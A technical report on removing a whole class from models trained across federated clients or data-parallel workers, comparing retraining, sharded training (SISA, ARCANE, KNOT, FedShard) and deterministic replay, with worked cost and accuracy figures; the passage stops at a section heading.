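# Removing a class from models trained across federated clients and parallel workers

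## How training is split across machines, and what it means to forget a class

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, truck, the digit 9, or a particular person's face. Training runs labelled examples through the classifier and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. The gradient determines these directions. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on some of its examples. This report is about removing one whole class, the forget class, from a model that many machines trained together, none of which held all the data.

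Operators want to remove a class for different reasons. Sometimes the label is no longer in use. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Update Selective Parameters*, give the example of a recommendation system that must periodically drop items after a change in the law or in the product range. In other cases, the data behind the label are bad. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK*, describe compromised participants who add a hidden trigger to images labelled "9", so that class has to be removed. A class can also represent a person, as in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026), which trains a face-recognition model on 200 people, with 400 photographs of each, and then removes one of them.

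The last case is the closest to privacy law, but *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023) points out that class removal presupposes that the person has a class of their own. In a model that estimates age from faces, the classes are age groups and one person's photographs are mixed with other people's, so removing a class cannot answer that person's request.

### Data-parallel training

The simplest way to divide the work keeps all the machines inside one training job. Each machine, or worker, stores a full copy of the model (a replica) and takes a different portion of the batch, the group of examples that serves for one step. Every worker $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$ on its own portion. The $W$ workers then exchange and average their gradients, an operation known as all-reduce, and each applies the same step to its own replica:

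$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} g_i$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. In an example from *The Life of a Token* (2026), eight processors each work through 65,536 tokens (fragments of words), for a joint batch of 524,288. The gradient they synchronise has about as many values as the model has parameters.

The replicas stay identical because they start identical and take identical steps. The software library PyTorch ensures that they start identical by copying the parameters of one process to all the others before training begins. If the portions are the same size, averaging their gradients gives the gradient of the whole batch, because the error on a batch is an average over its examples and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this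 by splitting a batch four ways. Every averaged gradient matches the single-machine gradient to within $1.49 \times 10^{-8}$, which is rounding error.

A data-parallel job is mathematically equivalent to training on one machine with a larger batch. This matters for unlearning because the worker that processed the pictures of trucks has no more of the truck class in its parameters than any other worker does.

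### Federated averaging

Federated learning is for data that cannot move and machines that cannot talk to each other after every step. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with phones in mind, whose photographs and typed text are too private to collect. The devices or organisations that train on their own data are the clients. In each round a server picks a random fraction of them and sends out the current parameters. Each chosen client trains for a while on its own examples and returns new parameters, and the server takes a weighted average:

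$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

In this formula, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is what client $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. A client with 3,000 examples counts three times as much as a client with 1,000.

If each client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, its result is $w_t - \eta g_k$, and the average is $w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$, a weighted version of the data-parallel step. Letting each client take many steps before the server averages reduces the number of communication rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with synchronised gradient descent.

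In federated averaging, the clients' models drift apart within a round, so the result no longer equals that of training on a single machine. Averaging models that have drifted may also fail. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better than either classifier on the full training set. Federated averaging therefore starts every round from a common model, which carries the influence of a class to clients that never held an example of it.

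### Which copies agree with one another

How much work a correction takes depends on how the copies of the model relate to each other. Synchronous replicas are easy to correct because they all have the same parameters between steps. The operator can correct one replica and broadcast the result to the others, as at the start of the job.

Clients' copies of the model match only at the start of a round. Local training then changes each copy differently, and a client that has missed ten rounds may still have the version from before them. The server can overwrite these copies with a corrected global model, but only when the clients reconnect. A phone that never reconnects keeps the old parameters, which still reflect training on the removed class.

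Removing a class is harder for inherited models, which start from another model's parameters, or from an average that included them, and are then kept as separate models. For example, a hospital might take the shared classifier and train it further for its own scanner. Overwriting the hospital's model with the corrected parent would destroy everything the hospital added, so the model needs its own correction. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) represents these relations as a graph with an arrow from each model to its descendants. If a class has to be removed from one model, it also has to be removed from all of that model's descendants.

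Liu and colleagues represent data-parallel training in the same graph, as sub-tasks that synchronise their parameters from time to time. This suits jobs in which workers run independently for long stretches. When workers synchronise at every step, the graph is unnecessarily complex because there is only one set of parameters to correct.

### The forget set

Let $D_k$ be the data of client $k$, $D$ the data of all clients together, and $c$ the forget class. The forget set $D_F$ and the retained data $D_R$ are

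$$D_F = \bigcup_{k}\,\{(x,y)\in D_k : y=c\}, \qquad D_R = D \setminus D_F$$

where $x$ is an example and $y$ its label. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, define class removal this way, and so does the survey by Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*.

Most of the difficulty arises because this set is a union across clients. No machine can form it, because the server has no examples and each client has only its own. Class removal therefore has to begin with every client deleting its own examples of the class, which is the first operation in Xu and colleagues' method. *FedCARE* (2026) computes the forgetting step on a single client, for instance the one with the most examples of the class, but it also requires all remaining clients to drop theirs before training resumes, because otherwise the next rounds would teach the model the class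 again.

The meaning of "class unlearning" is not quite settled. In *SCALE* (2026), it means removing one client's examples of a class at that client's request, while keeping everyone else's. The model may still recognise the class well afterwards, as it should. This is closer to what most of the literature calls sample removal, and the results are not comparable with those for removing the class entirely.

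Sample removal takes out some of a client's examples, whatever their labels. Client removal takes out everything one client contributed, and the client leaves the federation. In class removal, the clients normally stay because they still hold other classes.

Removing a class is the same as removing a client when that client holds every example of the class and nothing else, which is the condition Romandini and colleagues give. Suppose client A holds all 500 pictures of trucks in the federation and no other data. Then $D_F = D_A$, so both kinds of removal cover the same pictures. If A also holds 200 pictures of cats, class removal covers only the 500 truck pictures, while client removal covers all 700.

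Where the two tasks differ, removing a class may well be easier than removing a client. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) argues that different classes have little information in common, whereas two clients with ordinary photographs of cats give the model much the same information. With ten clients and the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10, a small pruning ratio of 0.2 was enough for its method to remove a class. The argument is convincing for trucks and cats, but less so for two breeds of dog or two faces among 200.

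### Even splits and label skew

The clients that hold data from the forget class are the ones that have to act, and in experiments the researcher decides which clients those are. Researchers make most federated datasets by dividing a public collection, such as the 60,000 small images in CIFAR-10, among simulated clients. A random split, often labelled IID (independent and identically distributed), gives each client roughly the same mixture of classes, so practically every client has some of the forget class to delete.

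Real clients are rarely so alike. Unequal class proportions across clients are called label skew, and researchers usually simulate it with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) gives each of 100 clients 500 images and draws a separate class mixture for each client. *FedLTLib* (2026) instead takes one class at a time and draws the share of it that each client receives.

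In both recipes, a parameter α controls the skew. A large α makes the clients nearly alike, while a small α concentrates a class on a few clients and leaves others with none of it. The recipes sample different quantities, so the same α can produce different skews in two papers.

Under strong skew, fewer clients must delete something, but the class has still affected the parameters of just as many clients.

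### Why subtracting the last update fails

A server that keeps the clients' updates cannot always make the model forget a class by subtracting the latest ones. A model with a single parameter $w$ shows why. Client A holds only the forget class, and its data pull $w$ towards 4. Client B holds none of it, and its data pull $w$ towards 0. The model starts at 0. In each round, both clients move halfway from the current value to their own target, and the server averages the two results with equal weight.

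| Round | $w$ at the start | A's update | B's update | $w$ after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +1.25 | −0.75 | 1.75 |

Without A's data, $w$ would have stayed at 0 throughout. Subtracting A's last contribution, half of 1.25, lowers $w$ only to 1.125. Subtracting A's contributions from all three rounds, 2.375 in total, overshoots to −0.625. That −0.625 is the sum of B's updates, which depend on the class even though B never held an example of it. In rounds 2 and 3, B's updates corrected a model that A had already moved, and they would have been zero without A.

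The dependence also exists in a real network, but it runs through millions of parameters and has no such simple form. Xu and colleagues write that removing one client's update from round $i$ changes the global model, which makes all later updates useless because clients computed them from the old model. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that are themselves divided between clients and a server.

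A class is in one respect harder to remove than a client. When a client leaves, the server can identify which updates came from it. But when each class is split evenly across clients, every update in every round mixes the effect of the forget class with that of the retained classes, so there is no separate set of updates to discard.

There is good reason not to rely on continued training to remove a class's influence after its examples are deleted. Romandini and colleagues tested this approach with a departing client. They simulated 500 clients, of which 4% took part in each round, and let one leave at round 50 of 100. With evenly distributed data, the client's influence remained measurable until the end, but with uneven data, the results matched those of a run without the client after a few rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether a class deleted from all clients would fade faster or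 slower than one client's photographs.

A correction by one client alone does not help much either. Jeong and colleagues observe that when a client unlearns locally and sends in the result, averaging dilutes it. With 20 clients of equal size, the correction has a weight of one twentieth, and if the other 19 still train on the class, their updates restore it.

### The retrained reference

The field agrees that forgetting should be judged against the retrained reference, which is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from scratch on the retained data $D_R$ alone. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole procedure, including its rounds, client selection and averaging, the original model trained on the full data $D$ is $\mathcal{A}(D)$ and the reference is $\mathcal{A}(D_R)$.

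Exact unlearning reproduces the result of retraining. Retraining runs differ from one another because the starting values, the order of the batches and the choice of clients vary by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore require an unlearned model to match the distribution of retrained models rather than any single model. Retraining meets this standard by construction, which is why Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, call it the gold standard. They add that retraining assumes the original clients and resources are still available. In a federation of phones, they often aren't available.

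Approximate unlearning only aims to come close. In the formulation of Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-FUM*, the predictions of the unlearned model $\theta_U$ and of the reference $\theta_R$ may differ by at most a small amount:

$$\Delta(\theta_U, \theta_R) \le \epsilon$$

Researchers can check this because they retrain a model for comparison. An operator who wants to avoid retraining has no $\theta_R$ to measure against, and must trust that the gap is similar to the one found in experiments.

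*Exploring Federated Unlearning* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists the distance between unlearned and retrained parameters among the main metrics for evaluating unlearning. But two retraining runs can themselves end with very different parameters, so a large distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart those runs are.

Class removal is usually measured with two accuracies. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class examples that the model still labels correctly, and retained accuracy is the same share for the remaining classes. Both should match the reference model's. The reference model's forget accuracy is close to zero because none of its training examples carried the label. The target is different in sample removal, where a model retrained without ten particular photographs of cats will still label most of them as cats. Retained accuracy may end up slightly above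 or below the original model's.

When shown a truck, the model should answer as a reference model trained without trucks would, which probably means calling most trucks cars. Romandini and colleagues instead consider it ideal for the answers to fall at random among the remaining classes, but random answers on only one kind of picture would reveal that something had been removed. A forget accuracy of zero is weak evidence of forgetting, because suppressing a single output achieves it and leaves everything else the model learned about trucks in place. Accuracy therefore needs support from other tests, such as attempts to infer whether an example was in the training data.

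### What retraining costs in traffic

Retraining a federated model means repeating the whole exchange of parameters. If $K$ clients take part in each round, the model has size $S$, and training lasts $R$ rounds, the traffic is

$$\text{traffic} = 2 \times K \times S \times R$$

with the factor 2 because the parameters travel to each client and back. ResNet-18, a common image classifier of modest size, has 11,689,512 parameters in the version that PyTorch distributes, and its file takes up 44.7 MB. With 20 clients, one round moves 2 × 20 × 45 MB, or about 1.8 GB. Retraining for 150 rounds then needs about 270 GB. An unlearning method that gets by with 5 rounds needs about 9 GB.

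In *Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling* (2025), 12 clients per round exchange a 1,078 KB model for 200 rounds, which by the same arithmetic totals roughly 4.94 GB of data transferred.

Whether 270 GB is a lot depends on who the clients are. McMahan and colleagues assumed phones that upload at 1 MB per second or less and join only a few rounds a day. At that speed, each upload of ResNet-18 takes at least 45 seconds. At five rounds a day, the 150 rounds take a month, while 5 rounds take one day. For twenty hospitals with fast connections, the traffic would hardly matter, and computing time would be the bigger concern.

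An unlearning method can reduce communication by sending less data in each round or by needing fewer rounds, and most methods do the latter. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) reports that retraining a model of 11.3 million parameters requires sending 42.73 MB per round. Six of the unlearning methods in its comparison send the same amount, while FUSED sends the least, at 0.98 MB. Karimian and colleagues, whose method removes clients or selected examples, report up to eight times fewer synchronisation phases than full retraining. They warn that methods with the same number of phases can transmit different numbers of bits.

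Data-parallel workers exchange a gradient the size of the model at every step, far more often than federated clients do, but they use the fast links of a data centre. Retraining them therefore takes more computation time than communication time.

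## Sharded training: retraining only the parts that saw the class

Retraining a jointly trained model takes a lot of compute because every example influences every parameter. If the training data is split among several models that are trained separately, each example influences only one model, and removing it means retraining only that one. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Machine Unlearning* to build SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). Deleting a few examples with SISA takes little compute, but deleting a whole class takes as much as retraining everything unless the operator divides the data with classes in mind.

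### Shards, slices and a vote

The operator divides the training data at random into $S$ shards of equal size and trains a separate model on each. This resembles data-parallel training without the all-reduce. The models never exchange gradients, so a photograph in shard 7 influences only model 7.

Each shard is a sequence of $R$ slices. Training starts on the first slice, continues on the first two, then on the first three, until the whole shard is in use. Before adding each slice, the operator saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current parameters. To remove a photograph from slice 30, the operator loads the checkpoint saved before slice 30 was added and resumes training without the photograph.

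To classify a new picture, the operator runs all $S$ models on it and takes the most common answer or averages their probabilities. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training a controller to weight the models, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would need retraining whenever someone deleted part of its training data.

SISA is exact relative to the ensemble that the same sharded procedure would have produced from the retained data, not relative to a single model trained jointly on that data, which may well be more accurate.

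### Why a few deletions are cheap

With 50,000 examples in 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining one model on 2,499 examples, a twentieth of the work. Slicing reduces this by up to another third on average, since the deleted example is as likely to be in a late slice as in an early one.

Several deletions at once may fall into different shards. For $K$ deletions from $N$ examples, Bourtoule and colleagues derive the expected number of examples in the shards that need retraining:

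$$\text{examples to retrain on} = N\,(1-q^{K}) - K, \qquad q = \frac{S-1}{S}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that one deletion misses a given shard, and $q^K$ is the chance that all $K$ deletions miss it. For 50,000 examples and 20 shards, leaving slices aside, the formula gives:

| Deleted examples | Examples to retrain on | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,499 | 5% |
| 10 | 20,053 | 40% |
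| 60 | 47,636 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 100% |

The savings almost disappear at 60 deletions, or three per shard, and Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at the same point in their experiments. Below that limit, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster after 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

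Small shards reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, sharding made retraining after 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting every shard's model from one pretrained on public data greatly reduces the loss. With the 100-class collection CIFAR-100 split into ten shards, ordinary accuracy then fell by only about 4 points.

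### Why a class is not

The last row of the table is a class. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 examples show trucks and that the operator has spread everything at random over 20 shards. The chance that a given shard has no truck is

$$0.95^{5000} \approx 10^{-111}$$

so every shard has trucks, about 250 of them. The operator must retrain all 20 models, each on its remaining 2,250 examples, which adds up to the full 45,000 retained examples. The dataset is a tenth smaller than before, but ordinary retraining benefits from that too.

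The checkpoints don't help either. With 50 slices per shard, each slice has 50 examples, about five of them trucks. The first slice contains no trucks in only about one shard in 200, so nearly every model has to start again from random parameters.

Smaller classes have the same problem. One ImageNet class is a thousandth of the data, but its roughly 1,280 photographs are still spread across all 20 shards. For a face-recognition model with 400 photographs of each person, the chance that a given shard has no photographs of a particular person is about one in a billion. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests on several shards among SISA's limitations, and removing a class is the extreme case.

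The amount of retraining depends on how many shards contain the class, which the operator can influence. Bourtoule and colleagues describe distribution-aware sharding, which reserves a few small shards for the examples that people are most likely to withdraw. In their test on three imaginary countries with different deletion rates, this reduced the number of examples used in retraining, and accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. An operator who expects to remove a particular class could similarly give it its own shard. Without knowing which class will be removed, the operator would have to isolate every class.

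### One model per class: ARCANE

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ARCANE*, do exactly that. They split the data by class and train one model on each part. An ordinary classifier can't learn from a single class, because always giving the same answer would be perfect. Each ARCANE model is therefore a one-class classifier, which learns what its own class looks like and treats everything else as an anomaly. Model $i$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f_i(x)$, and training pulls these lists towards a common point $r_i$ for all pictures of class $i$. The anomaly score of a new picture is its squared distance from that point:

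$$\text{score}_i(x) = \lVert f_i(x) - r_i \rVert^2$$

If only one model accepts the picture, its class is the answer. If several do, the lowest score wins.

Removing trucks then means deleting the truck model. The other nine were never trained on trucks, so they need no retraining and are the same models the procedure would have produced without that class. This holds only if no shared component, such as a pretrained starting model, was trained on trucks.

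Yan and colleagues did not test this case. They deleted randomly chosen examples, the setting SISA was designed for. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, deleting one photograph took 1/68 of the full retraining time with ARCANE and 1/15 with SISA, which had ten shards. On handwritten digits SISA was faster, at 1/73 against ARCANE's 1/29, because it had 50 shards and ARCANE had only ten, one per digit. ARCANE reached 1/2,891 when it trained on only the most informative tenth of the images, but that saving comes mostly from discarding data rather than from dividing it by class.

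How much accuracy ARCANE loses depends on the task. Before any deletion, it scored 95.28% on digits, where a single model scored 96.13%, and 89.3% against 90.10% on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset the gap was larger, 85.49% against 89.70%. This is plausible, because a model trained on only one breed of dog never learns what distinguishes it from another. ARCANE also needs one model per class, each as large as the single classifier it helps to replace, so a 1,000-class task needs 1,000 networks, and every prediction has to run all of them.

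A simpler method related to ARCANE stores only an average per class. In the version *SAFE* (2023) describes, an existing network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a class's prototype is the mean of these lists over its pictures. A new picture gets the label of the closest prototype. Deleting a class takes no computation, provided the network was not trained on that class. This method is less accurate than a classifier trained on large shards, so *SAFE* only mixes the prototype predictions into those of a larger ensemble.

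### Several classes per shard

An operator can also put a few whole classes in each shard, which is a middle option between random shards and one model per class. In *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) split CIFAR-10 into two shards of five classes each, so that each model still learns to tell its classes apart. They also arrange the slices within each shard by class. If the forget class is in the last slice, only that slice needs retraining, but if it is in the first slice, the whole shard does.

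When slices are arranged by class, a network that trains on cats and then only on ships tends to lose its ability to recognize cats, so Mahi and colleagues mix 30% of the earlier examples back into each later slice. They also add a gating network, a small classifier that picks which shard's model labels each picture. With two shards of three slices each, removing a class took 17.3 seconds on average, compared with 69.9 seconds for retraining a single model. Accuracy afterwards was 70.12%, compared with 75.78% for the retrained single model. The test set still included the deleted class, so neither accuracy could exceed 90%.

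Mahi and colleagues call the result exact, but that is hard to accept for the system as a whole, because the gating network was trained on pictures of every class and they leave it unchanged after a removal. They argue that it stores only which shard a picture belongs to. But its training pictures included trucks, so it may still send a truck to the shard that used to hold trucks. Bourtoule and colleagues decided against using a trained controller of this kind.

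The gate also accounts for much of the accuracy. Without it, the two-shard system scored 61.39% after a removal. Training took 95.5 seconds with the gate and 57.6 seconds without it, so retraining the gate too would add roughly 38 seconds to the 17 seconds of retraining and eliminate most of the time saved.

### Grouping clients: KNOT

In federated learning, the server holds no training examples, so it cannot move them between shards. It can only decide which clients train together. Su and Li (2023), in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning*, divide the clients into clusters and average parameters only within each cluster. The server combines the clusters' models once, at the end of training. When a client deletes data, only its cluster restarts training while the others continue.

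This requires asynchronous training, in which the server averages updates as soon as a minimum number have arrived. In synchronous training, the other clusters would have to wait for the one that restarted.

Su and Li's system, KNOT, chooses the clusters by two properties of each client $k$. One is its training time $T_k$. The other is its disparity $s_k$, which compares the client's first update with the average of all first updates and runs from 0, when they point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. Every cluster $n$ has a target value for both, $\tilde T_n$ and $\tilde s_n$, and the mismatch between client and cluster is

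$$d_{kn} = \sqrt{a^2(\tilde T_n - T_k)^2 + b^2(\tilde s_n - s_k)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each property. KNOT makes the worst mismatch as small as possible, then the second worst, and so on down the list. Each client joins exactly one cluster. With 100 clients in five clusters, each cluster must have between 10 and 50 members, because a tiny cluster would learn badly and a huge one would be expensive to retrain. Problems with yes-or-no assignments are often slow to solve. Su and Li prove that this one has the same solution as an ordinary linear program, which a standard solver handles in less than a second.

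When one client out of 100 deleted data, an asynchronous system without clusters took 2,036 seconds to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and KNOT took 85% less time. KNOT saved 52% on handwritten characters, 64% on shopping records and 33% on a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, where two clients deleted data. Most of the saving comes from using clusters, since random clusters saved 73%, 45%, 61% and 27% on these four tasks, respectively.

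Su and Li don't test the removal of a class, but it is easy to work out what would happen. Take 100 clients in five clusters of 20, and count the clusters with at least one client that holds the class:

| Clients with the class | Clusters to retrain, random assignment | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.97 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |

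The amount of retraining depends on how many clients hold examples of the class, not on how many examples they hold. Strong label skew can therefore greatly reduce the retraining needed, but when clients are assigned to clusters at random, most of that advantage is gone once a tenth of them have the class. If every cluster has it, all of them must retrain from the start, and the only remaining advantage is that the operator doesn't have to wait for slow clients.

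The last column shows what a server could save by placing all clients with trucks in one cluster. KNOT's assignment doesn't aim for this. Disparity is a single number, and a client full of trucks can have the same disparity as a client full of cats. A server that grouped clients by class would need to know which classes each one holds, and clients may not want to reveal that. It would also have to choose which class to favour, since a client with both trucks and cats can't be in two clusters without connecting them.

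### Merging the groups step by step

Clusters that stay apart until the end learn less from one another. *FedShard* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with small groups of clients and merges them in stages until one group contains every client. The server stores each group's model at every stage. If a client leaves, only the groups that included it need retraining.

Suppose 512 clients merge in pairs, which takes nine stages of equal length. If one client leaves, this affects 2 clients in the first stage, 4 in the second and all 512 in the last, for a total of 1,022 client trainings. Full retraining needs 9 × 512 = 4,608. In the experiments with 512 clients on CIFAR-10, the average time fell from 13,459 to 3,361 seconds, a factor of four. In a smaller test with 32 clients, *FedShard* reached 64.14% accuracy, compared with 62.92% for ordinary federated averaging.

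The amount of retraining needed to remove a class depends on where the clients that hold it sit in the tree. If eight clients have truck examples and sit on the same branch, the server repeats 1,032 client trainings, hardly more than for one client. If the eight are as far apart as possible, it repeats 2,544. If every first-stage group has truck examples, it repeats all 4,608.

The merging rule keeps training stable, but it probably separates clients that hold the same class, so removing that class takes more retraining. Wen and colleagues found that naive merging made accuracy collapse, and they prevent this by joining groups whose updates point in different directions. Clients with many trucks are likely to push the model in similar directions, so the rule would tend to put them on separate branches.

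### Choosing the partition

Each way of dividing the data makes one kind of request cheap. The following table assumes ten classes, with every client holding some of each:

| Division of the data | Remove one example | Remove one client | Remove one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 20 shards | retrain 1 model | retrain nearly all 20 | retrain all 20 |
| By client, 5 clusters | retrain 1 cluster | retrain 1 cluster | retrain all 5 |
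| By class, 10 models | retrain 1 model | retrain all 10 | delete 1, retrain none |

Random sharding requires one party to hold all the data, so it suits a data centre better than a federation. Most federated designs divide by client instead. Ng and colleagues describe FedCIO, which retrains inside one cluster and then combines the clusters' models in a single step. In HDUS, as Romandini and colleagues explain, each client gives its neighbours a small model that imitates its own, and the neighbours only have to drop that model when the client leaves. This takes as little computation as deleting ARCANE's truck model. But if a class is spread over all clients, all the small models have learned it, and removing it this way would mean dropping every one of them.

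A federation could also train a separate model for each class, using federated averaging among the clients that have data for that class. Removing trucks would then require no further training, and the server would only have to tell clients to delete their copies of the truck model. The drawbacks are that a client with ten classes would take part in ten trainings and send ten models per round, and the server would learn which classes each client has.

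Training can also be divided by both class and client cluster, so ten classes and five clusters give 50 models. Removing a class deletes five of them, and removing a client means retraining the ten in its cluster, about a fifth of the total work. Each model then learns from only one class and a fifth of the clients, so accuracy would probably drop further. *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (2024) describes the same trade-off for shards in general, where smaller shards take less work to retrain but give each model less to learn from.

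Storage is the smaller expense. SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each keeps 1,000 checkpoints, which take up about 45 GB for a ResNet-18. Storing them costs one to three dollars a month at the cloud prices Bourtoule and colleagues quote.

The operator has to partition the data before training starts, usually without knowing which removal requests will come. A model that many machines have already trained jointly has no separate parts to drop, and the scheme doesn't cover inherited models. To get an exact result for the joint model, the operator must retrain it or replay the recorded run without the class.

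## Replaying a data-parallel training run without the class

An operator who recorded a training run can repeat it without the class by deterministic replay. The machines go through the same batches in the same order, with the same random numbers, but leave out the deleted examples. The corrected model can match a reference run bit for bit. For a class of ordinary size, replay takes about as long as retraining, because the first batch already contains examples from the class and replay has to start there.

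### What the log contains

The version of replay that has worked on the largest models is trace-preserving replay, which its developers built for language models. The training program reads examples in microbatches, small groups whose gradients it adds up until it has enough for one step. For each microbatch it logs:

- the identifiers of the examples, in order
- the random seed
- the learning rate
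- the number of the current step
- whether the microbatch completes a step

A record takes 32 bytes in its compact form, which replaces the identifiers with a short fingerprint, so 800,000 microbatches need about 26 MB. The log contains no training text or gradients, so the operator must also keep the retained data and a checkpoint, which takes about 13 GB for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. All this has to be in place before training starts, because nobody can replay a model whose training left no such record.

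### From the checkpoint to the corrected model

To remove some examples, the operator copies the data without them and loads the last checkpoint from before any of them entered training. For each record in the log, in order, the program sets the original seed and learning rate and assembles the microbatch in its original order, with a dummy text of weight zero in place of each deleted example. At the end of each group it takes a step, unless every example in the group was deleted. It skips the step for such a group because the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) also uses running averages of earlier gradients and would move the parameters even if the new gradient were zero.

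If $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\ell_i$ the error on example $i$, the replayed gradient is

$$g'_t = \sum_{i \in B_t,\; i \notin D_F} \nabla \ell_i(\theta'_t)$$

where $\theta'_t$ are the parameters of the replayed run, not of the original one. This is why replay avoids the error of subtracting old updates: every gradient comes from a model that the class never moved.

"State-exact" means that every bit of the parameters and of the optimiser's running averages equals that of the reference run. "Trace-preserving" means that the reference run follows the original log, with the deleted examples contributing nothing. Ordinary retraining would reshuffle the retained data and fill every batch, so removing a tenth of the data would remove a tenth of the steps in each pass. Trace-preserving replay keeps the number of steps and lets the batches shrink.

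Either run produces a model that never trained on the class, provided the log doesn't depend on the class. Seeds and a random order are harmless. But if the operator lowered the learning rate when the error stopped falling, the trucks affected when that happened, and a replay that copies the logged learning rates also copies the trucks' effect.

### Equality tests on single GPUs

Tests of trace-preserving replay used three language models, each on a single GPU. Each test compared the replayed model with one from a separate run that followed the same log and gave the deleted examples zero weight.

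| Model | Further training on | GPU | Deleted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Wikipedia articles | RTX A6000 | four different selections | identical each time |
| Pythia 2.8B | Wikipedia articles | A100, 80 GB | a random 5% | all 2,775,208,960 values identical |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors | RTX A6000 | 400 of them | identical |

The optimiser states also matched. These comparisons would reveal hidden randomness or a program that still read the deleted data, but not a mistake common to both runs. The result also depends on the choice of checkpoint. In an earlier test on a toy model, the checkpoint already reflected some deleted examples, and the largest difference between corresponding parameters was 0.029.

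All three models had already been pretrained, and the replay did not repeat that pretraining. The same limit would apply to an image classifier that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Replaying its later training without trucks would not remove whatever it had learned from the trucks in ImageNet.

The tests also provide little evidence about behaviour, because the Llama model had probably learned too little from either the deleted or the retained questions for a deletion to show. It gave the correct answers to the retained questions a probability of only 0.165, whereas a model that other researchers had trained on them reached 0.88. For the deleted questions, the probability was 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after it.

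Nobody has tested this method on several workers. An early version of the design describes how it would work with the number of workers, the division of each batch and the communication algorithm all fixed. The experiments establish exactness only on a single GPU, and they delete individual texts rather than a class.

### Why the number of workers matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

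In data-parallel training, the number of workers determines which gradients each machine adds up before the all-reduce combines the partial sums. The order of addition within the all-reduce can also change. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that communication software chooses its algorithm based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout.

These rounding differences start out tiny and grow during training. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small language models several times with the same seed, data and batch size but different numbers of workers. Two runs with the same layout were identical in every bit. With 32-bit numbers, changing the layout moved an ordinary dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, 0.12 times as far from the original as changing the seed did. With 16-bit numbers, the figure was 0.58. For mixture-of-experts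 models, which send each word fragment to a few specialised parts of the network, it was about 0.8 at either precision. Changing the layout did not affect the models' quality.

A replay on six workers instead of eight would therefore probably give an equally good classifier, trained without trucks, but it would fail the equality test. The operator couldn't tell whether the mismatch came from rounding or from a truck image left in the data by mistake. The problem is worse when removing a class because the replay runs from the beginning, so a different layout affects it from the first step. In Xin's mixture-of-experts model, changing the layout at step 128 of 1,221 altered the final model substantially, while changing it at step 1,024 hardly mattered.

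### Three ways to get the same sums

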